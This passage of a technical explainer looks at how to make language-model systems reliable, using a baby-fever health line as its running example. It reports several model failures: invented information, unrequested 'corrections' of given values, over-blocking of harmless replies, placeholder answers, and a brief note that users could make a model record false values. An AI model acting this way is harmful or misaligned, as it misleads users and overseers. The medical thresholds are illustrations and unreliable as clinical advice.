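| Missing fact | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Reversed relation (such as who employs whom) | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Wrong relation | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
| Wrong person, place or thing | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |

If a health line with 1,000 calls a day used one of the large models at the same error rates, three to five messages a day would lack a required item. The rates are probably lower in English, because all the models did worst in Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. But Kimi K3 gave higher scores than human annotators did on the texts that both rated, so it may have missed some errors.

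Some errors resembled corrections. Llama 4 Scout received a record that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote the real year, 1620, although it had been told to preserve every value. A model on the health line could likewise replace an unusual fever threshold with the familiar one. On average, though, texts written from false records scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts written from true ones, and telling the models to treat the records as authoritative made almost no difference.

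The result also depends on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed with people less than Kimi K3 did, scored the same difference at 0.18 points. Kutomanov cites a larger discrepancy from a test in which answers had to satisfy ten instructions at once. A model judge passed 66% of the answers, but code that checked the same instructions passed 21%. An operator should therefore compare a judge's ratings with human ratings before trusting its error rates.

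### From "now" to "soon"

A simple check on the health-line message could search it for a keyword from each of the five items:

```python
required = ["three months", "38.4", "111", "now", "999"]

def passes(message):
    return all(word in message.lower() for word in required)
```

The correct message passes. The following one passes too:

> Your baby is under three months old and has a temperature of 38.4 °C, so it would be sensible to call 111 soon and let them know. If the baby becomes hard to wake, call 999.

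It reads well and covers the age, the temperature, both phone numbers and the timing. But it turns an instruction into a suggestion and "now" into "soon", so a parent could reasonably wait until morning. The check still counts "now" as present because it matches those letters inside the word "know".

Searching for whole words would fix this case but not a message that begins "Now that you have taken the baby's temperature, it would be sensible to call 111 soon". Searching for the phrase "call 111 now" would wrongly reject "ring 111 straight away" and accept the dangerous "there is no need to call 111 now". A keyword search only finds strings of characters, but urgency depends on how the words in a sentence combine. It also cannot detect additions, so the advice about a lukewarm bath would pass if all five keywords were present.

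Many error classifications have no clear category for this problem either. The metric *XQDT* (2026) separates missing, extra and incorrect content. The softened message has nothing missing or extra, and a judge may not consider "soon" incorrect. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has a category for misleading statements, which fits better, but a model has to detect them.

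### Four remedies

The operator can use code to write all of the message, write part of it, or check what the model has written. The table assumes the code has the right values.

| Remedy | Dropped item | Invented item | Softened "now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template for the whole message | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Template for all five items, with free text around it | Impossible | Possible in the free text | Free text can weaken it |
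| Model writes everything, entailment check afterwards | Usually caught | Usually caught | Perhaps caught |
| Approved wording for the critical sentence, model writes the rest | Possible outside that sentence | Possible outside that sentence | Surrounding text can weaken it |

A fixed template is a sentence with gaps that code fills in, such as "Your baby has a temperature of {temp} °C. Call 111 now." The operator can test it with every permitted value, which should expose mistakes such as "was United States", which a nationality template in Dušek and Kasner's work could produce. Templates can sound stiff, but the loss of fluency may be small. Crowdworkers only slightly preferred the neural wording in Moryossef and colleagues' system to the wording of an older system based entirely on grammar rules.

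Writing templates for many situations takes work, and language models can help. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) describes agents that write a rule-based text generator. Developers can read and test the rules before anyone uses them, so the model doesn't have to be reliable on every call.

An entailment check compares meanings, so the language model can use any wording. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. Dušek and Kasner (2020) used one in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* to find omissions and additions. Their software checks for omissions by testing whether each required fact follows from the generated text, and for additions by testing whether the whole text follows from the facts.

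In one example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is by the river. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The entailment model gave a probability of 0.97 that the location follows from the text, but only 0.04 for the pub, which the text omits. The probability that the text follows from the facts was 0.11, because the facts include nothing about children.

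On restaurant descriptions written by a text-generation system, this method agreed with expert judgements 97.8% of the time on whether a text contained an error, and a script of search patterns written for that dataset agreed 99.5% of the time. On descriptions written by people, who vary their wording more, the method agreed 70.0% of the time and the script 88.5%. Current language models also vary their wording, so the lower figures may better indicate how well these checks would work on their output, although newer entailment models could do better.

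"Call 111 soon" does not imply "Call 111 now", so the check should in principle catch the softened message. But Dušek and Kasner tested it on text about restaurants and encyclopaedic facts, not on degrees of urgency, so an operator would have to try it on pairs of correct and softened messages before relying on it. The check would miss a change of order, since the facts stay the same.

False alarms matter less if the system has a safe fallback. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain an error and the checker classifies 95% of both good and bad messages correctly. It catches 95 of the bad messages, misses five, and rejects 495 good ones. If code replaces every rejected message with a fixed template, the parents in those 495 cases still get the right advice in plainer words.

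With approved wording, the operator fixes only the most important sentence, such as "Call 111 now", which clinicians might approve, and lets the model write the rest. Code should insert that sentence directly rather than relying on the model to copy it. Software can also force the model to produce the exact words by limiting what it can write at each step, but inserting a finished sentence is simpler.

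The text around the sentence can still undermine it. If the model writes "This is probably just a cold, but to be on the safe side:" and code adds "Call 111 now", the message contains every approved word but is still too weak. The operator can put the critical sentence first and limit the model to an opening or closing remark that contains no medical information. Checking that remark for additions is easier than checking the whole message, because any medical claim in it is an error.

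The mother may also ask whether it can wait until morning. If the model answers freely, it can soften the advice, so the operator needs approved answers to likely follow-up questions as well.

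## Systems in which code decides and the model only talks

A model that phrases a decision needs something to decide for it. If code does that, the code needs facts, and callers supply those facts in ordinary speech. The model therefore works at both ends of the system. It turns the user's words into facts, code decides what to do, and the model puts the decision into words. On the telephone health line, the chain for the mother with the ten-week-old could look like this:

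| Step | Done by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model | "She's ten weeks old, she's 38.4 and she feels boiling" | Age 2.3 months, 38.4 °C, seems hot |
| Decision | `young_baby_rule` | The three facts | `URGENT_ADVICE` |
| Phrasing | Model or template | The label and the facts | "Your baby is under three months old and has a temperature of 38.4 °C. Call 111 now." |

The code also controls the conversation leading up to a decision. If the function returns `ASK_TEMPERATURE`, the model phrases the question and reads the mother's answer.

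### Correct code with wrong facts

Programmers test a rule like this at its boundaries, where `>` and `>=` give different results. The age boundary also needs a definition of "three months". One solution is to have the model record the date of birth and let code count the completed months:

```python
def completed_months(born, today):
    months = (today.year - born.year) * 12 + today.month - born.month
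    if today.day < born.day:
        months -= 1
    return months
```

For a baby born on 10 July who doesn't seem hot, the boundary tests are:

| Day of the call | Completed months | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 2 | 37.9 °C | `NEXT_RULE` |
| 9 October | 2 | 38.0 °C | `URGENT_ADVICE` |
| 10 October | 3 | 38.0 °C | `NEXT_RULE` |

All three results match the NHS rule. The function also handles odd cases, such as a baby born on 30 November, who turns three months old on 1 March because February has no 30th.

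These tests do not cover the reading step. Suppose the mother's thermometer shows Fahrenheit and she says "100.5". That is 38.06 °C, just above the threshold. If the model drops the half degree and converts 100, it passes on 37.8 °C, and the code returns `NEXT_RULE` for a baby who doesn't seem hot. If the model passes on 100.5 as a Celsius value, the code returns `URGENT_ADVICE`, which is correct only by luck, because the same mistake with a normal reading of 98.6 °F would also lead to urgent advice.

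The model can get ages wrong in the same way. If a mother says "she's three months on Saturday", her baby is still under three months. But if the model records the age as 3, the code skips the rule for babies under three months and moves on to the next one.

### How the error rates combine

Let r be the probability that the model reads the facts correctly, d the probability that the code then decides correctly, and p the probability that the model phrases the decision correctly. If the steps fail independently, the whole chain succeeds with probability r × d × p. With invented rates of 98%, 100% and 99%, that is:

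0.98 × 1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

Out of 1,000 calls, about 30 would go wrong, 20 of them in the reading step.

Independence means that the model is no more likely to phrase a call badly if it has misread it. In practice, a language that the model handles poorly could cause both errors. The assumption makes little difference at rates this high, because the chain would succeed 98% of the time if every phrasing error fell on a misread call and 97% if none did. The value of 1 for the code means only that it carries out its rule correctly, and the rule may not be right for every baby.

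Some misreadings are harmless. For example, reading 38.4 °C as 38.6 °C leads to the same advice. But many decisions depend on more facts than this one does. If the model reads each fact correctly 98% of the time, it would read all of 16 facts correctly only about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶).

In *Benchmark Underestimates the Readiness of Multi-lingual Dialogue Agents* (2024), GPT-4 read between 55.6% and 80.3% of turns correctly, depending on the language, when scored against the benchmark's own labels. Many of those labels were wrong. After a manual check that corrected them and improved the labelling scheme, reading accuracy was between 89.6% and 96.8%, and more than 99% of replies were correct. If the code between reading and replying were perfect, the system would handle roughly 89% to 96% of turns correctly, and most of the failures would be reading errors. GPT-4 is an old model, so current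 ones may read better.

### Three ways to write the policy

A dialogue system's policy is the part that chooses the next step. In the three designs below, most or all of the policy is code.

Rasa, a company that sells software for building chatbots, calls its design CALM. The developer writes each task as a flow, which is a list of steps with any necessary branches. A flow for the fever rule could be:

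```yaml
baby_fever:
  description: advise a caller whose baby may have a fever
  steps:
    - collect: date_of_birth
    - collect: temperature
    - collect: seems_hot
    - action: apply_young_baby_rule
```

In *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024), the model translates each message into a few commands, so the flow does not need to list what callers might say. If the mother begins with "My baby's burning up, she's 38.4", the commands would be `StartFlow(baby_fever)`, `SetSlot(temperature, 38.4)` and `SetSlot(seems_hot, true)`. Software stores the values and runs the flow until it reaches a missing fact, in this case the date of birth. The model sees the whole conversation, so it can interpret replies that make no sense alone. In one of Rasa's examples, a customer answers "sadly" when asked about travelling in economy class, and the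 model records a yes.

If the user changes the subject, the software puts a new flow on top of the old one and returns to the old one afterwards. The model can start flows and set values, but it can't rewrite the steps. Bocklisch and colleagues claim this prevents a malicious user from overriding the business logic. But a user could still get the model to record a false value, which may be enough to obtain the wrong decision.

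*Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Genie Worksheets, a system developed at Stanford University. The developer fills in a form that lists the facts the system needs, the conditions under which it needs them, and what to do once it has them. Genie Worksheets don't require a fixed order of steps.

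After each message, an algorithm goes through the form in a set order. It deals with any question from the user, requests any confirmation that is due, carries out the actions that are ready, and asks for the first missing fact. For the health line, it might produce the instruction `ASK(baby, temperature)`, which the model would turn into a question. The model also translates the user's messages into changes to the form, using the current form and the previous turn rather than the whole conversation. The form keeps the earlier facts, so the model doesn't have to find them in a long transcript.

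*CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is meant for experts who can't program. The expert draws a graph in which some nodes request facts and others call outside software or give information. Conditions on the connecting lines determine which node comes next. GPT-4o translated these graphs into Colang, NVIDIA's programming language for controlling chatbots. The expert and a developer can test and correct the translation before anyone uses the system.

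During a conversation in CoDial, a smaller model reads the facts and the generated code chooses the next step. If no condition in the code applies, the model chooses instead, which happened for 25% of actions in one test. Most of these were simple actions such as saying goodbye, but the model's choices matched the reference only 52% of the time.

### How well the three designs work

| System | Who ran the test | Test | Result | Comparison |
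|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Rasa, its vendor | 71 scripted banking conversations | 95.8% passed | 47.9% for an older Rasa design |
| Genie | Its developers | 62 people with one of three tasks | 82.8% reached their goal | 21.8% for GPT-4 Turbo with the same tools |
| CoDial | Its developers | Choosing the next action in recorded conversations (STAR) | 60.1% correct | 47.0% when a model chose every action |

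Rasa's older design sorts each message into one of a fixed list of categories, so it has trouble with messages that fit several or none. Rasa's developers used the 71 conversations as a guide when building both assistants, so the pass rates show how well each design could be made to handle known cases. The conversations cover different situations, such as corrections and interruptions, but not different ways of saying the same thing, which makes them weak evidence of how well each assistant interprets messages.

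The Genie study is more informative because real people used the system. Joshi and colleagues randomly assigned them to Genie or to GPT-4 Turbo, which called the tools and wrote the replies on its own. For restaurant bookings, 91.6% of Genie users and 54.5% of GPT-4 Turbo users reached their goal. For university help-desk tickets, which involved more conditional rules, the figures were 80% and 0%. GPT-4 Turbo invented information in 16 of 31 conversations and submitted some requests too early. Only about ten people used each system for each task, and the researchers judged the conversations themselves. A current model would presumably do better without Genie than GPT-4 Turbo did.

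A coded policy can also make the choice of model less important. On a benchmark of banking conversations, GPT-4o-mini and the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo both scored 82.5 out of 100 for choosing the right action when used with Genie. GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 55.1.

Shayanfar and colleagues measured how much the reading step hurts performance. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of conversations about booking hotels, taxis and similar services, CoDial succeeded in 54.6% of conversations. When the researchers gave it the correct facts instead of letting the model read them, it succeeded in 75.3%, so reading errors accounted for nearly half of its failures. On STAR, supplying the facts raised accuracy by less than three points, though those facts were only approximate. The MultiWOZ result may also overstate the problem, because many of the benchmark's conversations combine several tasks and CoDial was designed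 for one task at a time.

### Triage, running plans and therapy

Medical flowcharts are already close to code, since each is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends with a recommendation, such as seeing a doctor. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 of them from an American Medical Association family guide. The system chooses a flowchart using the patient's age, sex and opening sentence. A model then interprets each answer, and the system moves on only if the answer is a definite yes or no. Otherwise, it asks again.

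The right flowchart was among the three closest matches for 95.29% of opening sentences. When the system had to choose one, it was right 84.66% of the time. Errors often involved related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. If the system chooses the wrong flowchart, it can follow every step correctly and still give the wrong advice, and it cannot detect the mistake.

The researchers also report 99.10% accuracy in following the flowcharts. Each of the 37,200 tests paired one question with one simulated answer, so this figure is per answer, not per conversation. Holding back when uncertain also counted as acceptable, even if the answer was clear. The most serious error, misreading an answer and moving on, occurred with 1.9% of short answers such as "Nope" and 0.35% of detailed ones.

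If a patient had to answer ten questions and the errors were independent, about 91% (0.991¹⁰) of conversations would have no unacceptable step. Multiplying by the 84.66% rate of choosing the right flowchart gives about 77% of conversations with the right flowchart and no unacceptable step. The estimate is rough because many paths have fewer questions and some errors would be harmless. Language models wrote all the test answers, so the study does not show how well the system would understand real patients.

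In *SafeRun*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes training plans for runners. The model translates a runner's request into function calls, such as one that sets Tuesday as a rest day. A solver, which is software that searches for a solution satisfying a set of constraints, then produces the schedule. It enforces five safety rules:

- There are at most two intense sessions a week.
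- Intense sessions are never on consecutive days.
- The weekly distance stays below a set maximum.
- No single day accounts for more than half of the week's distance.
- Intense running makes up at most a tenth of the week's distance.

All of SafeRun's plans passed the safety test, but the test checked the same five rules that the solver enforces. The 100% score therefore confirms that the solver works, but not that the plans prevent injuries. The researchers note that the rules, which come from a coaching book, may need adjusting. A dangerous plan can still pass if the weekly maximum is too high for a particular runner.

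When five models were given the rules only in the prompt, an average of 79.1% of their plans followed them. This rose to 97.6% when the models could write their own planning code. GPT-5, the best of the five, reached 99.8% with the prompt alone, so the code added very little. The code helped Qwen3.5 much more, since only 62.0% of its plans followed the rules with the prompt alone.

SafeRun was less successful at giving runners what they asked for. A model judge scored its plans 81.5 out of 100 on this, compared with 80.3 when the models wrote their own code. A plan can satisfy every safety rule and still put the rest day on the wrong day because the model misread the request. The benchmark included only requests that the rules allowed, so it did not test what happens when a runner asks for something unsafe.

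Therapy is harder to turn into code. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Matters*, ran an eight-day randomised trial with 66 Farsi speakers, who were not recruited as patients. All three chatbots in the trial used GPT-4o:

- **State machine (22 people):** separate agents led the user through 12 stages of a self-help therapy and shared a long-term memory.
- **Single agent (23 people):** one agent received the same therapy instructions in a single long prompt.
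- **Plain GPT-4o (21 people):** the model had no therapy instructions.

Participants rated the chatbots from 1 to 5 on seven measures. Only the ratings of how natural the conversation felt differed statistically significantly, averaging 3.96 for the state machine, 3.04 for the single agent and 3.21 for plain GPT-4o. This difference would remain significant after correcting for testing seven measures (p = 0.0018). Plain GPT-4o averaged highest on empathy, though not significantly. The study did not measure clinical outcomes.

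The state machine may not have caused the difference in naturalness. The chatbot that used it also had the memory and a more personalized choice of exercises. Its messages averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 for the single agent and 635 for plain GPT-4o, and shorter messages may feel more like conversation. The code also didn't fully control the progress of the therapy, because a model judged whether the user had said enough to move to the next stage.

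### The judgement in the reading step

The main objection to these systems is that they may only move the hard judgement into the step where the model interprets the user's message. Writing code that gives a suicidal user a crisis line number is easy, but the model still has to decide whether "I can't do this any more" refers to a job or to being alive, which is difficult.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, provide the most direct evidence on this problem. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled four checks for the replies of mental-health chatbots:

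- In a crisis or after a mention of self-harm, the reply must include a crisis number.
- If the user's problems are at least moderately severe, the reply must refer them to a professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine.
- If the user mentions self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not encourage it or give a numerical target.

Code applies the checks to 16 facts about the user's message and the reply. One fact comes from a text search for 988 (the US suicide and crisis line) or 911 (US emergency services). Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, supplies the other 15. Software tested the decision rules on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

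The researchers compared this system with the same model acting as a judge, which received the text of the rules and decided directly:

| Outcome | Facts, then code | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a false crisis alarm | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed a reply that needed a crisis number | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked the reply in a harmless conversation | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Demanded a crisis number that was already in the reply | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |

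Most of these results support the objection. Formally checked rules did not make the system more accurate, because they were applied to unreliable facts. The model seems to have flagged signs of crisis too often, judging by the clinicians' labels.

The last row supports keeping the decision in code. When the researchers asked the model whether the reply contained a crisis number, it answered correctly for 54 of the 55 replies. It could identify this fact but misapplied the rule. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the coded system had the result of the text search and the judge did not.

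The reading step can be sensitive to how questions are worded. In a later revision, the researchers changed the rules to reflect the clinicians' decisions and reworded the questions for the model. The share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0% on 500 prompts that most of a panel of safety models had classified as harmless. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, so the rewording caused most of the increase. A narrower definition of acute distress led the model to leave acute distress undetermined in 56 conversations, all of which the code treated as crises.

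Because the system records the facts and rules behind each verdict, Lyu and colleagues could trace the increase to this definition. They would have had much less evidence of the cause with a model that judges directly. The blocking was still harmful, though, and they conclude that the system is not ready for users.

### Ways to catch misreadings

The operator can have users confirm the facts. Genie's answers show how it understood the question, and it asks for confirmation before any action with consequences. In the user study, it interpreted 91.4% of turns correctly, and conversations lasted about ten turns. If every misinterpretation had made its conversation fail, only about 41% of conversations would have succeeded (0.914¹⁰), but 82.8% did. Users must have corrected many of the misinterpretations, or the misinterpretations did not matter.

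On the health line, the question could be: "Your baby was born on 29 July and her temperature is 38.4 °C. Is that right?" Code should insert the stored values into this question. If the model wrote the question from the conversation, it might repeat the mother's words correctly even though it had stored different values. If callers noticed nine out of ten misreadings, the hypothetical reading accuracy of 98% would rise to 99.8%, and the success rate of the whole chain would rise from 97% to about 98.8%.

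Confirmation works best for facts the user knows. A mother can correct a date of birth, but a person in a crisis may not be able to say whether "moderate distress" is accurate.

**The code can treat a missing fact as the riskier case.** `young_baby_rule` already asks for a missing temperature, but it would crash if the age were missing, because Python can't compare a missing value with 3. The operator could add a line that treats an unknown age as under three months.

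Lyu and colleagues used this approach for all 16 facts, and only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged. Another 364 received an extra line recommending professional help, nearly always because the model had left the severity of distress or impairment undetermined. Ignoring undetermined facts would have reduced the number of blocked replies from 80 to 24, while sending every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. The clinicians kept the cautious default after seeing these figures, though there is no evidence yet that it catches crises the alternatives would miss.

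A cautious default has less of a downside on the health line, where the system needs only a few facts and can ask for them. But the default doesn't help if the model records a wrong value, such as ten months instead of ten weeks, because no fact is missing.

Operators can also test the reading step on labelled conversations before callers depend on it. Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding Tests*, a trial feature of its software, compare the model's commands with the ones a developer has listed as correct. The software scores each message separately, even if the model misread an earlier one, and reports errors by command type. For the health line, the messages should include ages in days and weeks, temperatures in Fahrenheit, and corrections such as "sorry, 38.9, not 37.9". The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the model or the prompt, since even a reworded question can change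 the readings.

Such tests require agreement on the right answers, which is harder to reach for judgements about a person's state of mind than for converting 100.5 °F to Celsius. The two clinicians in Lyu and colleagues' study both rated 94 conversations, and the study settled their disagreements on 52 of them by using the more experienced clinician's rating as the reference label. If experts disagree this often, a low score may be due as much to problems with the labels as to the model's mistakes.

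### Decisions that resist being written as rules

Age and temperature suit this design because they have definite values that code can compare with a threshold. Other decisions are harder to write as code.

**The condition may itself be a judgement.** "Acute distress" can be the name of a variable, but the name doesn't define what the model should count as acute distress. Deciding when a therapy user has said enough about a painful event also takes judgement. An operator can sometimes replace a judgement with questions about things people can observe. For example, "Did she wake up when you changed her nappy?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is she unusually drowsy?"

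Several weak signs may matter only in combination. A baby who is slightly warm, feeding a little less and crying differently might worry an experienced nurse even if no single sign crosses a threshold. Code can add up points for such signs, but someone has to choose the points, and the signs' effects may not simply add together. The clinicians in Lyu and colleagues' study chose a simpler rule, in which severity is the higher of two ratings, one for distress and one for impairment, so two moderate ratings never produce a high severity.

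**The risk may appear only over time.** Lyu and colleagues' system examines one message and one reply at a time. A user whose messages become slightly more hopeless each day could pass every check, because the model may read each message correctly without detecting the change. Code could compare the readings over several days, but the researchers have not tested their system on longer conversations.

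Experts may not agree on what the rule should be. One disputed question in the study was whether self-injury without suicidal intent should trigger the crisis number. One clinician decided that it should, and the rule then applied to every conversation. Writing the rule down usefully exposed the disagreement, but a different panel might have chosen differently.

**The rule's author may not foresee the relevant fact.** `young_baby_rule` has no input for blue lips or for a baby who is hard to wake. The operator can add a rule that sends the call to a nurse whenever the caller reports a symptom the code doesn't cover. CALM's command for handing a conversation to a person could serve this purpose. But the model still has to recognise blue lips as a symptom and issue the command, so this safeguard also depends on the reading step.

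## What fixed structure costs and gains against free generation

Code can use a model's output only if the output has the right form. For example, `young_baby_rule` needs an age, a temperature and a true-or-false value. Many operators therefore fix the form of the model's replies as well as the procedure around them. Both kinds of structure have drawbacks compared with free generation, in which the model chooses content, order and form.

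### How constrained decoding works

An operator can ask for a form in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, where software limits which tokens the model can write next. The operator supplies a grammar (a set of rules for valid text) or a schema (a list of the required fields and the type of value each can hold). The most common format is JSON, which would represent two of the mother's facts as `{"temperature": 38.4, "seems_hot": true}`.

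The software repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token.
2. A parser compares the text so far with the grammar and returns the tokens that may come next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

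Suppose the model has just written `"seems_hot":` and is choosing between three tokens:

| Token | Original probability | Allowed? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| false | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| true | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |

The output will now be valid whichever token the software picks. But if the mother said her baby feels boiling, the right value is `true`, and the model will write `false` 60% of the time. Without the constraint, it would have written "probably" half the time, and code would have rejected that reply, so the health line could have asked again.

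### How a valid answer can be an unlikely one

The software checks only whether a token can begin or continue a valid answer, not how likely the model is to finish it. Suppose a badly designed schema allows only two answers, "call 111 now" and "no action needed". The model starts with "no" 60% of the time, nearly always because it is about to write "no time to lose, call 111". It starts with "call" 30% of the time.

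Both words can begin a permitted answer, so the software keeps both and rescales them to 67% and 33%. After "no", however, the only permitted ending is "action needed", to which the model gave a 5% chance. These are the results:

| Reply | Free generation | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| "call 111 now" | 27% | 33% |
| "no action needed" | 3% | 67% |
| "no time to lose, call 111" | 57% | 0% |
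| Anything else | 13% | 0% |

If the software had chosen between the two permitted answers by their full probabilities, 27% and 3%, it would have picked "call 111 now" nine times out of ten. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 equally likely valid strings, only one of which begins with 0. That string should come up one time in 17, but removing invalid tokens at each step produces it half the time. According to *GrammarRL* (2026), correcting the distortion exactly would require the total probability of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical to calculate. An operator can reduce the problem by listing the permitted answers in the prompt and choosing labels that don't start like other natural replies.

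Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that the method cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the schema permits that answer and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. This is because the method only divides the answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1. In the example, the probability of "call 111 now" rises from 27% to 33%. But the proof counts a right answer in the wrong form as a failure, so it ignores the 57% of replies that gave good advice in other words. That is reasonable if the software can't use such replies. It is less reassuring if the operator could have replaced them with a safe template, because the constraint turns many visible failures into valid but dangerous advice.

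### The dispute over required formats

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that required formats harm reasoning. They gave five models school math word problems (GSM8K), puzzles about the last letters of four names, and puzzles about tracking shuffled objects. The prompts asked for ordinary text, JSON or one of two similar formats. The table shows four of the models' results on the word problems when the format was requested but not enforced.

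| Model | Correct in text | Correct in JSON | JSON replies that software could not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.75% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.07% |

Tam and colleagues conclude that unreadable replies were not the main cause of the losses. Their conclusion holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share of unreadable replies is nearly as large as the loss for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B.

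Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return valid JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the last-letter puzzles fell from 56.7% in text to 1.8% in JSON mode. All of its JSON replies put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. But on a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, JSON mode raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 41.6% to 84.9%. They suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents mistakes in choosing one.

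In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but some of his criticisms are easy to check. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. The study also used a second model to extract answers from replies. On one set of recorded text replies, a strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of cases, the second model in 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns in 61%.

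Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. With enforced structure, scores rose from 77% to 78% on word problems, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on shuffled objects. This is good evidence that the large losses came from the set-up, but weaker evidence for his claim that structure improves performance, since the gain on last letters is six of 150 questions.

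The result also depends on the model. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced Kurt's findings on Llama 3 8B and then tested GPT-4o-mini, where text and enforced JSON did about equally well on two of the tasks. On shuffled objects, text scored 95% and enforced JSON 90%. With three worked examples in the prompt, text scored 93% and enforced JSON 66%.

### Newer measurements

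Comparing free text with enforced JSON changes two things at once, because the prompt asks for the format and the software enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated them. These are the averages for six open models on maths, science and logic questions:

| Set-up | Correct answers | Replies in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | – |
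| Prompt asks for a format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Prompt asks for it and software enforces it | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement cost another 1.6 points and made far more replies usable.

Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt stayed the same. Their results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, but the two studies scored malformed replies differently. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer even if the format was wrong, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if software couldn't extract the answer. An operator whose code crashes on malformed JSON should therefore expect results closer to those of Nguyen and colleagues.

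Some of their gains also came from giving the software more information about the answer. For the last-letter puzzles, the schema required exactly as many letters as there were names. Such restrictions gave gains of up to 17.4%, which were more consistent than those from enforcing the format alone. Forcing the model to begin its reasoning with a set phrase was less reliable. It usually helped but lowered one model's score on competition maths by 6.6%.

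Three newer closed models in Lee and colleagues' study scored higher on average when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. All three are small or fast versions, so the results may not carry over to the leading models. But when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, another format with labelled fields, its maths score fell by 59 points. The model produced valid XML but filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers.

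A likely reason for the losses in open models is that a required format changes how much reasoning the model writes. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. In an extreme case reported in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored about 60% on hard maths problems with free reasoning and 51% in JSON mode. It scored 10% when it had to reply with a function call, because it filled in the call without writing any reasoning first.

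### Reasoning first and constraining only the answer

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, give a theoretical reason to let a model reason before it answers. A model performs a limited amount of calculation for each token. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to reach its answer within the calculation for one token. They prove that it then can't solve some problems that it could solve by writing out steps, such as whether a route connects two points in an arbitrarily large network. The proof assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computational complexity. It also covers only grammars with a finite number of outputs, so it doesn't apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field.

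CRANE lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, `<<`, then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, `>>`. In one problem, a man hires a vehicle and gets some hours free. With the grammar enforced throughout, the model wrote a valid formula that wrongly included the free hours in the charge. When it wrote freely, its formula had a syntax error. With CRANE, the formula was valid and correct.

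| Model | Measure | Grammar throughout | Free reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct formulas | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Valid formulas | 99% | 82% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | Correct formulas | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| QwQ-32B | Valid formulas | 91% | 87% | 88% |

Some formulas were still invalid with CRANE, perhaps because the constraint begins only if the model writes the opening marker. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a similar method in which particular tokens trigger the constraint.

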